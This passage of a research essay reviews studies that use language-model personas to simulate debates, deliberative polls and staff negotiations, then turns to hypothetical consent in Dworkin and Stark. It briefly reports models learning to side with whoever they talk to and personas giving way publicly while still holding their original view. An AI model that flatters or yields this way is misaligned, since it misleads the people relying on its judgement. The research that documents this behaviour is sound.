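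Giving the model a full life story made it no more accurate than giving it four demographic facts. Averaged by question, the gap between its answers and the surveys was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four facts and 31 with the full story. The other five models were 23 to 31 points from the surveys, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons.

### Debates and sealed monologues

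To test influence, Jang and colleagues put six personas in a debate, three on each side. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers privately asked each persona which position it was closer to. The personas never saw their earlier answers to this question.

The simulated debates looked like real deliberation. Agents responded to one another's points more often as the rounds went on, and 35 to 50 per cent of the agents changed sides. Most groups that began evenly split ended with a clear majority.

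The researchers then ran the same agents in what they call a sealed monologue, where each agent saw only its own earlier messages. The table gives the average number of GPT-6-sol agents, out of six, that supported the first position at the end. Every group started with three supporters.

| Question | After a debate | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
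| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare before better school curricula | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans before housing priority for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The monologues serve as a control because the agents in them can't hear anyone else. The agents' final positions were nearly the same in monologues as in debates, differing by less than half an agent in five of the six models when averaged over all questions. A change of side in a debate therefore isn't evidence that another agent's argument caused it.

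Much of the movement probably came from the model's bias towards particular answers. On most questions, nearly all 640 personas had first chosen the same side, so the researchers had to search for dissenters to fill a balanced group. The group then moved back towards the usual answer. Groups that began unanimous on one side also tended to end up close to groups that began unanimous on the other. Asking the agents again without any discussion changed 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers.

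The agents influenced each other somewhat. In individual groups, the results of a debate and a monologue differed by about a third of an agent more than the results of two monologues did. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were divided at the start. Agents may influence each other more when the model has no strong leaning of its own.

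Adding one line to the prompt in the first round, naming the side the agent supported, had a much larger effect. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to at most 1 per cent, and in the other models it fell to between 1 and 27 per cent. The line reduced switching even when it assigned an agent a side it hadn't chosen.

The agents seem to have based their opinions on their own earlier messages. In a related test, agents began by arguing for an assigned side, and none later switched. When the researchers hid agents' own messages before asking for their opinions, 47 per cent changed sides. Hiding the messages of another agent on the same side had no effect.

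An employer who simulated a staff discussion could therefore get persuadable staff by leaving out a single line, or immovable staff by adding it. Reading the transcript wouldn't reveal the problem. AI judges rated the debates in which nobody changed sides at least as highly as the others for reasoning, respect and responsiveness. These ratings are rough, since two researchers who rated a sample themselves agreed only weakly with each other on most measures.

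### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

The real panel took part in a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced information. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then take the survey again.

In 2017, South Korea held such a poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were about 30 per cent complete. According to Participedia, 478 people attended the orientation and received a 70-page sourcebook, with a chapter by each side, before a three-day final session. Jung (2017) reported in the *Korea Times* that 59.5 per cent of the 471 who voted wanted to resume construction. President Moon Jae-in had promised to halt it but accepted the decision.

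Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. They chose these people to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's profile contained only age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents gave an opinion, read a short summary of each side's case, and debated in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side.

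| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

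All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, missing the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. A prediction that the first survey's result would hold would have missed by about 2 points.

The panel's steady figures don't show how much opinion changed, because they exclude the undecided, who fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent of the panel. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 39 per cent. When agents could also choose "undecided", between 11 and 67 per cent did so at the start, depending on the model, and up to 27 per cent did so after the debate.

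Most panel members voted to finish these two reactors, but Power Magazine reported that 53.2 per cent of the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power. A model that guessed people's votes from their general attitude to nuclear power could easily get the result wrong.

Where two real groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, each model correctly identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. Including party affiliation in the profiles may have helped, since the earlier personas had none. But the models' estimates of each group's support for the reactors were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

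Reading the summaries moved five of the six models towards halting, while the real panel moved slightly the other way. The researchers wrote the summaries for the study and didn't test them on people, so the wording may have caused some of the shift.

Reminding agents of the real person's first answer brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took whichever side was stated in the reminder. Even when an agent had reached the opposite view after reading, it followed the reminder at least 88 per cent of the time. An agent with no first answer to repeat, such as one simulating an employee who has never thought about archive searches, wouldn't benefit.

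All six models could state the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but they didn't reproduce it when simulating the participants. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

The researchers also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous message, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. The study has no human figures for comparison. People may also trust experts more than fellow participants, but they would normally know whether they had made the argument themselves.

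The simulation simplified a long event. The agents had five facts about each person and no experts or moderators, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Individual answers from the later surveys weren't public, so the researchers could compare only totals. The results are strong evidence against this simple kind of simulation, but much weaker evidence about what a better one could achieve. Jang and colleagues leave open the possibility of using simulated debates to find arguments.

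### Other comparisons with real discussions

Tests against an American deliberative poll gave similarly poor results for different models. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event in which 526 voters discussed national policy. Five questions measured voters' hostility towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average hostility was 0.21 points lower after the event.

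The researchers gave personas of the participants the same briefing materials. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, but their hostility fell five to seven times as much as the real participants' did. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real participants had also met their opponents and heard from experts. When Wali and Tayyab added messages from other agents, GPT-5.1's personas came closer to the human result, but Gemini's overshot it by even more.

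They also replaced the policy briefing with articles on topics such as pasta and chess. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas each became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in people who had discussed politics at the event. As with the sealed monologues, the agents' opinions changed even though they had received no relevant argument.

Simulated groups also tend to agree more than real ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's original answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the simulated groups without reasoning and 96 per cent of those with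 reasoning.

The agents agreed more often with reasoning switched on, but they could still agree on a wrong answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 per cent of the groups with reasoning still agreed, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Switching on reasoning in a simulated staff meeting could therefore make false agreement more common.

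In this experiment, the agents did influence one another. Without reasoning, 31 per cent of groups agreed when the agents couldn't see each other's messages, and 87 per cent when they could. With reasoning, the figures were 91 and 100 per cent, so most of those groups would have agreed without communicating. How much agents influence each other evidently depends on the model and the task, so anyone who simulates a discussion should also run a version without communication for comparison.

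Training on real conversations can bring simulations closer to people. In *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), 2,788 Americans discussed disputed topics in groups of four. Each person stated a private opinion on a six-point scale, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and stated an opinion again. The researchers simulated these discussions with agents given each person's demographic traits, first opinion and reasons for it.

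Convergence here means the drop in the spread of opinion within a group, measured by its standard deviation. The drop was 0.10 points in the human groups and 0.34 in groups simulated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, whose agents moved too readily towards the people they talked to. After the model was trained on other groups' conversations, its figure was 0.06, much closer to the human one. One participant distrusted mainstream news throughout. The untrained model had this person say they had changed their mind and finish at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained model kept the original view.

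This is the most encouraging of these results, and the improvement also appeared with two other small models and on topics that weren't in the training data. But Chuang and colleagues still found differences in how individuals changed their minds. The agents also started from each person's real opinion and reasons, so an employer would first have to ask the staff for theirs, and would need recordings of similar discussions to train on.

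The trained representatives that Jarrett and colleagues tested also did well, but the people they stood in for saw only an AI mediator's statements, not one another's opinions or criticisms. The experiment therefore supports simulating one step of a mediated process, but does not show whether models can reproduce the effect of people talking to each other.

### What a fair replication would need

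Stronger models with reasoning switched on would improve the simulations, but the models would also need better information about the participants. Researchers could interview people before a deliberative poll and build each agent from that person's interview and survey answers, which predict opinions much better than demographic facts do. They would also need each participant's answers from before and after the event. The America in One Room data include these, so researchers could use them to develop a method before trying it on a new poll.

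The final test should use a poll whose result the models can't have seen. The researchers would publish their simulated result before the real participants meet, which would also stop them from picking the best of many runs afterwards. The agents would get the same materials as the participants, along with the experts' answers and the moderators' questions.

Real participants usually remember what they thought at the start, but they can still change their minds. Jang and colleagues' agents often switched positions when they weren't reminded of their initial views, and rarely did when they were. Researchers should test several kinds of reminder on earlier discussions and choose one before the new poll, since they could otherwise pick whichever gave the right result.

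To measure how much participants influence each other, researchers would also need comparison groups of people. Some could read the materials at home without discussing them, and others could just answer the survey twice. The Shin-Kori figures don't show how much panel members learned from each other and how much they learned from the experts or worked out alone. Without data from comparison groups, nobody can say how much influence a realistic simulation should show.

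One poll wouldn't be enough to test simulated deliberation. At Shin-Kori, the balance between the two sides hardly changed, so a model whose answers never changed could have done well if they were close to the public's at the start. *DeliberationBench* notes that substantial changes in average opinion are not uncommon in such polls, and a good test would include some polls with those changes. The official margin of error at Shin-Kori was also 3.5 points, which is small enough to reveal the errors of these six models but too large to rank several good ones.

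Wali and Tayyab recommend a similar check before any practical use: hold a small real deliberation on the same subject, simulate it, and compare how opinions change in each. They would reject a model whose simulated opinions shift in the wrong direction on questions about group identity, even if the average shift looks right.

A model that passed would still have predicted only a majority vote. Construction went ahead although about 40 per cent of the Shin-Kori panel still opposed the reactors at the end. An employer looking for terms everyone could accept would have to test the simulation against real negotiations instead.

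## False consensus among personas produced by one model

An employer may need a rule on archive searches before it can test its simulation against real negotiations. Suppose ten simulated staff personas all accept a proposed rule. If one model played all ten, their agreement may come from the model's training or from the way the designer ran the discussion, and may not be evidence of what the employer's staff want. This is false consensus, and it may be why the agents in Anthis and colleagues' discussions of AI swarms had always agreed by the fifth round.

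Some rules benefit everyone, so real staff and accurate personas would both accept them. But the transcript would look the same if the consensus were false. To interpret it, the employer needs to know how often its simulation would produce agreement if the real staff disagreed.

### How personas come to agree

Personas from one model draw on the same training text and the same later training in what a good answer looks like, so they may hold similar views before any discussion. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviewed 1,980 simulated discussions of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The five agents in each group rated arguments and ranked policies before and after the discussion. Before it, their answers differed from one another only about a third as much as those of human participants.

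Human participants' answers moved closer together over an assembly, while the agents' answers moved further apart, so discussion didn't cause the similarity among the agents' answers. An observer who looked only for agents changing their minds would therefore have missed the problem. Adding personas in a pilot did not reproduce the human pattern.

Models also learn in training to side with whoever they are talking to, because people tend to reward answers that side with them. A persona may then side with another persona as it would with a user. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, had two agents, an analyst who relied on evidence and an ethicist, debate 362 topics without telling them to agree. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of their final statements averaged 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the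 score compares texts, and two opponents writing about the same topic also produce similar texts. The model was also very small.

False consensus shows more clearly in voting records. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), one model at a time played six or seven characters who wrote a constitution for a community of AI agents. Half of the 40 sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon. One model's Hegemon voted against 94 per cent of the provisions, but with two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals in those sessions already read like a cooperative character's, so the other characters hadn't persuaded it to agree.

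The failure had no visible effect on the constitutions, which covered much the same themes with or without a Hegemon. The characters decided by majority, so a single dissenter could not block anything. In a negotiation where everyone has a veto, the same failure would turn a refusal into unanimous agreement.

Other personas start out disagreeing but give way during the debate. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents firm positions for or against subsidies for electric cars. The agents answered the same six questions after each of 20 rounds. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. With discussion, only 60 per cent of the agents running on Claude Opus 5 finished on the side where they had started, while agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash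 stayed in two separate camps.

In the debates studied in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Agents that give way may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the models' internal activity and found that agents who yielded to a majority still represented the premise they had started from.

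An agent whose position softens may have accepted an argument, drifted out of its role or started to echo its partner, as Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Engine*. A transcript doesn't show which of these happened. Their system keeps each agent's position outside the language model. It extracts the arguments an agent receives, scores their strength and updates the position by a fixed formula, so a designer can trace every change to particular arguments. But the formula is the designer's assumption, and the record of changes explains the behaviour of the simulation, not of the people it represents.

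### Known answers and conflicts of interest

Convergence can be a good sign when a question has a known answer. If ten agents check a calculation and one finds a mistake, the others should change their answers, because they share a goal and the evidence gives them all a reason to reach the same conclusion.

The staff who would refuse to let a manager approve searches aren't making a mistake of this kind. Some of them have complained about that manager and would be worse off under the rule. If a persona representing them drops its objection because the others argue well for finishing projects on time, the simulation loses the information the employer wanted.

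Real employees sometimes drop an objection after hearing how the alternatives would burden their colleagues, and on Scanlon's theory they sometimes should. A persona can therefore be right to change its mind, but it is wrong if the person it simulates would not have done so. People often keep their opinions. In the 2,495 records of human discussions that Yang and colleagues used, 1,379 participants ended with exactly the opinion they started with.

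Flechtner describes an aim better suited to such conflicts, which political scientists call meta-consensus. Participants may still disagree about what to do, but they agree on how the considerations bear on the options and why they disagree. In the simulated discussions, gains in meta-consensus were small and occurred mainly on tractable questions, much less on ethically contested ones. The discussions still scored about as well as human ones for respect and justification, so high scores on those measures did not indicate large gains in meta-consensus.

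### The number of independent voices

Even on questions with known answers, agreement is reassuring only if the agents don't share the same errors. A standard formula from statistics puts a number on this. If n voices have errors that are equally correlated, with correlation r between any two, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voices. To see where this comes from, suppose each of n personas estimates the share of staff who would accept a rule, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

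σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

while the average of k independent estimates has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the formula.

Seven personas with a correlation of 0.8 count as 7/5.8, or about 1.2, independent voices. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 7/4, or 1.75. Adding personas soon stops helping, because the number of independent voices can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, even a hundred personas count as less than 1.25.

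The formula assumes all errors are about equally large and every pair is equally correlated. It describes averages and vote counts, so it doesn't give the chance that a simulation misses the one person who would veto. The correlation r is between errors, not answers, so ten employees who all want higher pay will give the same answer without sharing any error. To measure r, a designer needs real people's answers to many questions.

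An employer that simulates the same negotiation 50 times learns how consistent its model is, but not how far the model's usual answer is from what the staff would say. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that samples from one model are correlated because some questions are harder for it than others. On a single question, the samples scatter independently around the model's usual answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) confirmed this for rough numerical estimates. Once the question was fixed, the remaining errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of almost zero. The usual answer can still be wrong, and different models were often wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 after allowing for extreme cases.

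*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their judgements with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between four and six votes.

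Ten personas from one model could well be even less independent than those nine different models, though instructions that give the personas opposed interests may make some of their answers differ more.

### A different model for each perspective

If shared training causes false consensus, giving each party a different model should reduce it. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested this with a system called the AI Council. Three agents each argued for one policy over three rounds. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the policies without seeing one another's rankings. Each judged the policies by an assigned value, such as security, efficiency or simplicity.

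Sela ran 120 deliberations on two questions. The options for the child welfare question were intensive support for families, placing children outside the home, and standard practice. The options for the housing question were rent control, looser building rules, and public housing. In some deliberations one small model played every role, and in the rest each evaluator ran on a different small model.

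Sela measured agreement by first-choice concentration. If v of the seven evaluators choose the most popular policy, it is

(v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

so an even split would score 0 and unanimity scores 100 per cent. Five votes out of seven score 57 per cent.

| | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all evaluators | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| A different model for each evaluator | 46.1% | 22.9% |
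| Different models, weighted by coherence | 40.8% | 26.6% |

Using different models substantially lowered concentration on both questions. The most popular policy's average support fell from 5.6 to 4.5 votes out of seven on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

On housing, using seven models instead of one changed the result. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations. With seven, rent control won 15 of 35 and public housing 12, and the rest went to looser building rules or ended in a tie. Someone who had used only the one-model version would have seen nearly unanimous results that depended heavily on the choice of model. On child welfare, intensive support won almost every time in both versions. It offered families more resources than the other options, so real people might well have favoured it too.

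The extra disagreement wasn't necessarily more accurate. Three of the seven evaluators were assigned the same value, security. When they ran on different models, one consistently voted for established methods on child welfare, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. They were supposed to represent the same perspective, so this difference came from the models. An employer could likewise get a dispute between two personas whose real counterparts want the same thing.

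The last row of the table shows an attempt to correct for this. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value, and evaluators with low scores counted for less. On child welfare, this reduced concentration because many of the low-scoring evaluators had sided with the majority. On housing, concentration rose slightly, though not significantly, because the two highest-scoring perspectives both tended to favour looser building rules. Weighting by quality gives more influence to the interests that the models represent well. Sela recommends reporting the weighted and unweighted results together.

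Sela had also let the evaluators read one another's criticisms. They switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported. The evaluators were small models, and stronger ones may weigh criticism better. The experiment also had no human participants for comparison. Flechtner thinks the differences between model families are too small to make a group of models as varied as a group of people.

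### From 6 to 95 per cent consensus

The procedure for reaching a decision can matter even more than the choice of model, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In Ricaud and Galushko's sessions, the software loaded the characters in alphabetical order, so the same one always spoke first. That character supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose source the researchers could trace, compared with about 15 per cent for most of the others.

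In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) simulated debates about five ethical dilemmas between the person who has to decide, the person most affected and a third party. They varied the procedure across four designs and counted how often all three agents agreed.

| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may propose new actions, and a moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% |
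| Agents see the synthesis and may accept it, ask for changes or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator combines the requested changes, and agents accept or reject the result | 95% |

In the third design, no agent rejected the synthesis outright, but each agent asked for a different change. In the fourth, the moderator addressed nearly all of these requests, and the agents could no longer ask for further changes. The 95 per cent refers to 78 of the 82 debates that reached the final vote, out of 100 that began.

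Cooper and Velásquez conclude that the agents revise their positions when someone addresses their objections. Human mediators also collect objections and build a package, so the rise in agreement could partly reflect a better procedure. The few rejections also made sense, because they came from parties with a lot to lose, such as a future pedestrian in a dilemma about self-driving cars.

But the dilemmas and the parties' interests were the same in all four designs, so a consensus rate by itself is weak evidence about those interests. A simulated agreement is evidence that real people would agree only to the extent that the simulation reaches agreement less often when they wouldn't. Suppose real staff would accept half of the rules that an employer considers. If a simulation reaches consensus on 95 per cent of those rules and on 90 per cent of the others, a consensus raises the probability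 that staff would accept a rule only from 50 to 51 per cent. If the simulation reached consensus on only 20 per cent of the rules staff would reject, the probability would rise to 83 per cent.

The debates had no human answers to compare with, so nobody knows the rate of false agreement in the fourth design. In one useful test, the moderator would leave out one party's request but present the proposal as a combination of all three. If that party still accepted, it would be responding to how the proposal was presented more than to its terms. Cooper and Velásquez warn that "procedural multi-stakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent".

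### What the group agrees to

Discussion can also change the terms that personas accept. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas and asked how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first answered alone. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma in pairs or groups of three for up to six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement.

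When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable when discussing it in a group than when responding alone. GPT-4.1 showed a significant shift only in groups of three. When the harm was less direct, discussion made no significant difference.

Human groups shift in the same direction, so a simulation with this bias could appear realistic. Researchers attribute the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found other patterns in language models, and these varied by model. Some groups of models seemed to care less about the rule, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. A simulation that matches human groups on average, but for different reasons, may stop matching them when the case changes.

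A search of Chloe's archive is much less drastic than these dilemmas and may not trigger the shift. But it is similar in that one absent person bears a burden so that several others can benefit. A designer who adds personas to make the decision fairer to her could create a group that is more likely to overrule her.

Agreement also doesn't show that the terms are good. In the buying and selling tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models reached deals easily, but the deals were often lopsided or inefficient. Across 160 tasks, Claude's deals were efficient, meaning that neither side could have done better without hurting the other, only 21.2 per cent of the time. They were both efficient and fair 8.5 per cent of the time.

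### Negotiations that never end in agreement

Under other conditions, models almost never agree. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had five agents negotiate regulations for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would decide any unresolved issues. One scenario was about trading by banks, and another was about who loses electricity first in an emergency. The agents reached no agreement in 314 of 315 runs.

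Andric explains the problem by distinguishing a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which behaves as people plausibly would. That includes hesitating, conceding late and settling for an imperfect deal. Simulating affected parties requires a sampler, but developers mostly improve models as solvers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 answered every turn with a counter-proposal in every run.

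Holding out could be reasonable if the authority will settle everything anyway. But under the same rules, simple scripted agents that made concessions as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Real negotiations over U.S. regulations have reached full consensus in about a third of cases.

The models did reach agreement after a small change to the prompt. Andric had each agent keep private notes under five headings, including its own concessions, the other side's concessions and the issues still open. Of 180 runs with these notes, 141 ended in agreement. Neither giving agents a ready-made summary of the concessions nor letting them think freely before each turn had this effect. Andric doesn't consider the version with notes realistic either, because most of its runs ended in the same kind of compromise. No documented human setting produces the same ending every time, so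 a simulation that nearly always ends in agreement is unrealistic, as is one that never does.

A simulated refusal can therefore be as misleading as simulated agreement. If David's assistant relies on a simulated negotiation in which Chloe never compromises, it may wrongly conclude that she would have refused any search.

### Checks a designer can run

Before any negotiation, a designer can test whether the personas hold opposed interests. The employer could create a manager who wants unlimited searches and an employee whose archive contains a complaint about that manager, then ask each of them privately about a rule that gives the manager access. If both accept it, the personas have failed the test, as the Hegemon did, and any later agreement between them will be weak evidence that the real parties would agree.

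Another check uses a case in which no deal is possible. Suppose the employee will accept a search only for at least $500 in compensation, and the employer will pay at most $300. Any agreement would leave one of them worse off than no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, calls the share of such cases that end in a deal the false agreement rate. It also records how the other cases end, because an agent that recognises an impossible deal and rejects it does better than one that keeps talking until time runs out. A few runs aren't enough, since the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent if 20 runs produce no false agreements. The designer should also include cases in which an obvious deal exists, or a model that always refuses will pass.

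Running the negotiation on several models shows whether the result depends on one of them. In the electric car experiment, the same protocol produced near-consensus with some models and lasting division with others. The employer should not rely on any single result if the models disagree. Agreement makes the result more credible, but less than it would if the models made independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, as do more accurate models. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

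The designer should collect private votes before and after the discussion, because a single round of debate may remove the disagreement. Private votes may reveal personas that gave way only in public, but they don't always help. In the group discussions simulated by Chuang and colleagues, the untrained model's agents converged even more in their private opinions than in their public messages.

A control without interaction, like Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues, shows whether discussion caused the agreement. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran such a control on a second set of personas with more mixed views. With Claude Opus 5, the spread of opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it, so discussion explained none of the convergence. With GPT-4.1, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it. The agents in this control also wrote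 no statements, so it can't separate the effect of hearing others from that of arguing one's own case.

These checks can expose a false consensus, but a simulation with plenty of disagreement isn't necessarily faithful. In Andric's electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning made varied moves, softened its positions in 93 per cent of runs and never took the same path twice, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. A designer could also easily fake variety by instructing four of the ten staff personas to object to every rule. This would match the amount of dissent in a workforce that splits 60 to 40, but those four personas would also reject the rule that lets each employee choose a trusted colleague, which the real minority would accept.

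## What hypothetical consent can justify

Even a simulation that passed all these checks would establish only what people would have agreed to. Philosophers have long debated whether that fact can make an action permissible or obligatory, mostly using examples about card games and hospital patients.

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and losing blood, and a doctor gives her a transfusion to save her life. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion. She can't give it, but she would if she were awake. Now suppose she is awake and just as willing, and there is time to ask her, but the doctor starts the transfusion without asking. She would have agreed in both cases, but most people would probably think the doctor wronged her only in the second. So the fact that she would have agreed can't by itself justify treating her without consent.

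### Why a hypothetical contract doesn't bind

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, a 1973 article about Rawls. Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose them. Dworkin granted that they would and asked why this should matter to people who never made the choice. He argued that an actual contract is a reason to hold the parties to its terms, even if one of them misjudged their own interests when signing, but that a hypothetical contract gives no such reason because it is "no contract at all".

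A player might have agreed to many rules if someone had proposed them before the game, but that doesn't entitle the others to enforce rules she never agreed to. Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because she knows she is going to win. She would certainly have agreed to throw in such hands if asked before the game. For Dworkin, pointing this out is only a way of arguing that the proposal is so fair and sensible that nobody without winning cards would oppose it. If she can answer that argument, she has no separate obligation to throw in the hand, because she never actually promised to.

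Sometimes a hypothetical agreement doesn't suggest that the terms are fair. A player might have accepted a rule only because she badly wanted to play, which is no reason to hold her to it when nobody proposed it. Similarly, if someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, a court couldn't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin thinks Rawls's argument has the same fault. People who know nothing about their own talents may choose cautious principles, but this is a poor reason to enforce those principles against someone who knows her talents and would do better under different ones.

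Dworkin objects only to treating "you would have agreed" as a reason to enforce terms against you, over and above the reasons that would have led you to agree. He accepts that those other reasons may justify enforcement. He also thinks that if a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and there is every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving it, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The owner of the painting would have agreed only in different circumstances, before he knew its value, whereas the patient's will favoured the transfusion in the actual circumstances when the doctor acted. Dworkin therefore concludes that the patient lost nothing by not being consulted.

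This explanation seems too broad. The awake patient also wanted the transfusion when the doctor acted, so by the same reasoning she lost nothing either. If she has a complaint, she must have lost something other than the treatment she wanted. Dworkin brings up the medical case only to set it aside, and doesn't consider what else she might have lost.

### Justifying rules to the people who live under them

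Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts what she calls the "standard indictment" of hypothetical consent, that it can't create obligations. If someone weeds her garden unasked, he can't collect $25 by pointing out that she would have agreed to pay it. But she argues that the objection doesn't apply to many theories, because they use hypothetical consent for other purposes.

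Appeals to hypothetical agreement are easier to defend in moral theories. Hardly anyone believes that the duty not to harm people depends on our having consented to it, so hypothetical agreement doesn't have to stand in for actual consent. It is meant to show that people have reason to follow a principle of their own accord, which is different from giving someone the right to force them to follow it.

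Political theories are harder to defend because states use force. Stark therefore distinguishes legitimacy, which means that political principles or institutions are justified, from political obligation, which is a citizen's duty to obey them. Someone in the United States can accept that Canada has a legitimate government without owing it military service. This sense of legitimacy is weaker than the usual one, in which authorities may impose legitimate decisions. Hypothetical consent can establish legitimacy in the weaker sense, but the duty to obey and the state's right to coerce people who disobey need another basis. Rawls, for example, relied on a natural duty to support just institutions.

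Rawls and Thomas Nagel both suggest that living in a society comes as close as possible to being voluntary when everyone has reason to accept its principles. Stark finds this somewhat misleading, because a woman who has surgery against her will doesn't have it voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it.

Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* illustrates the distinction with the card game Hearts. Suppose the players haven't agreed to ban hearts from the first trick. If one of them plays a heart, the others can't hold her to a ban by saying that she would have accepted it before the game. But the fact that she would have accepted it still helps show that the ban is a reasonable rule, and in that sense a fair one. It stops a player from losing the hand on the first trick through an unlucky deal, so players who want an interesting game of skill have reason to choose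 it.

Dworkin could answer that the rule's reasonableness now provides the whole justification and that consent adds nothing to it. Stark thinks this gets the order wrong. Neither God nor nature has fixed the purpose of card games, so a reasonable rule just is one that ideal players would choose. She likewise assumes that no independent order of value determines what is just in politics, so just principles are those that people have reason to accept. She also assumes that people are moral equals, so nobody may coerce others merely to serve their own ends.

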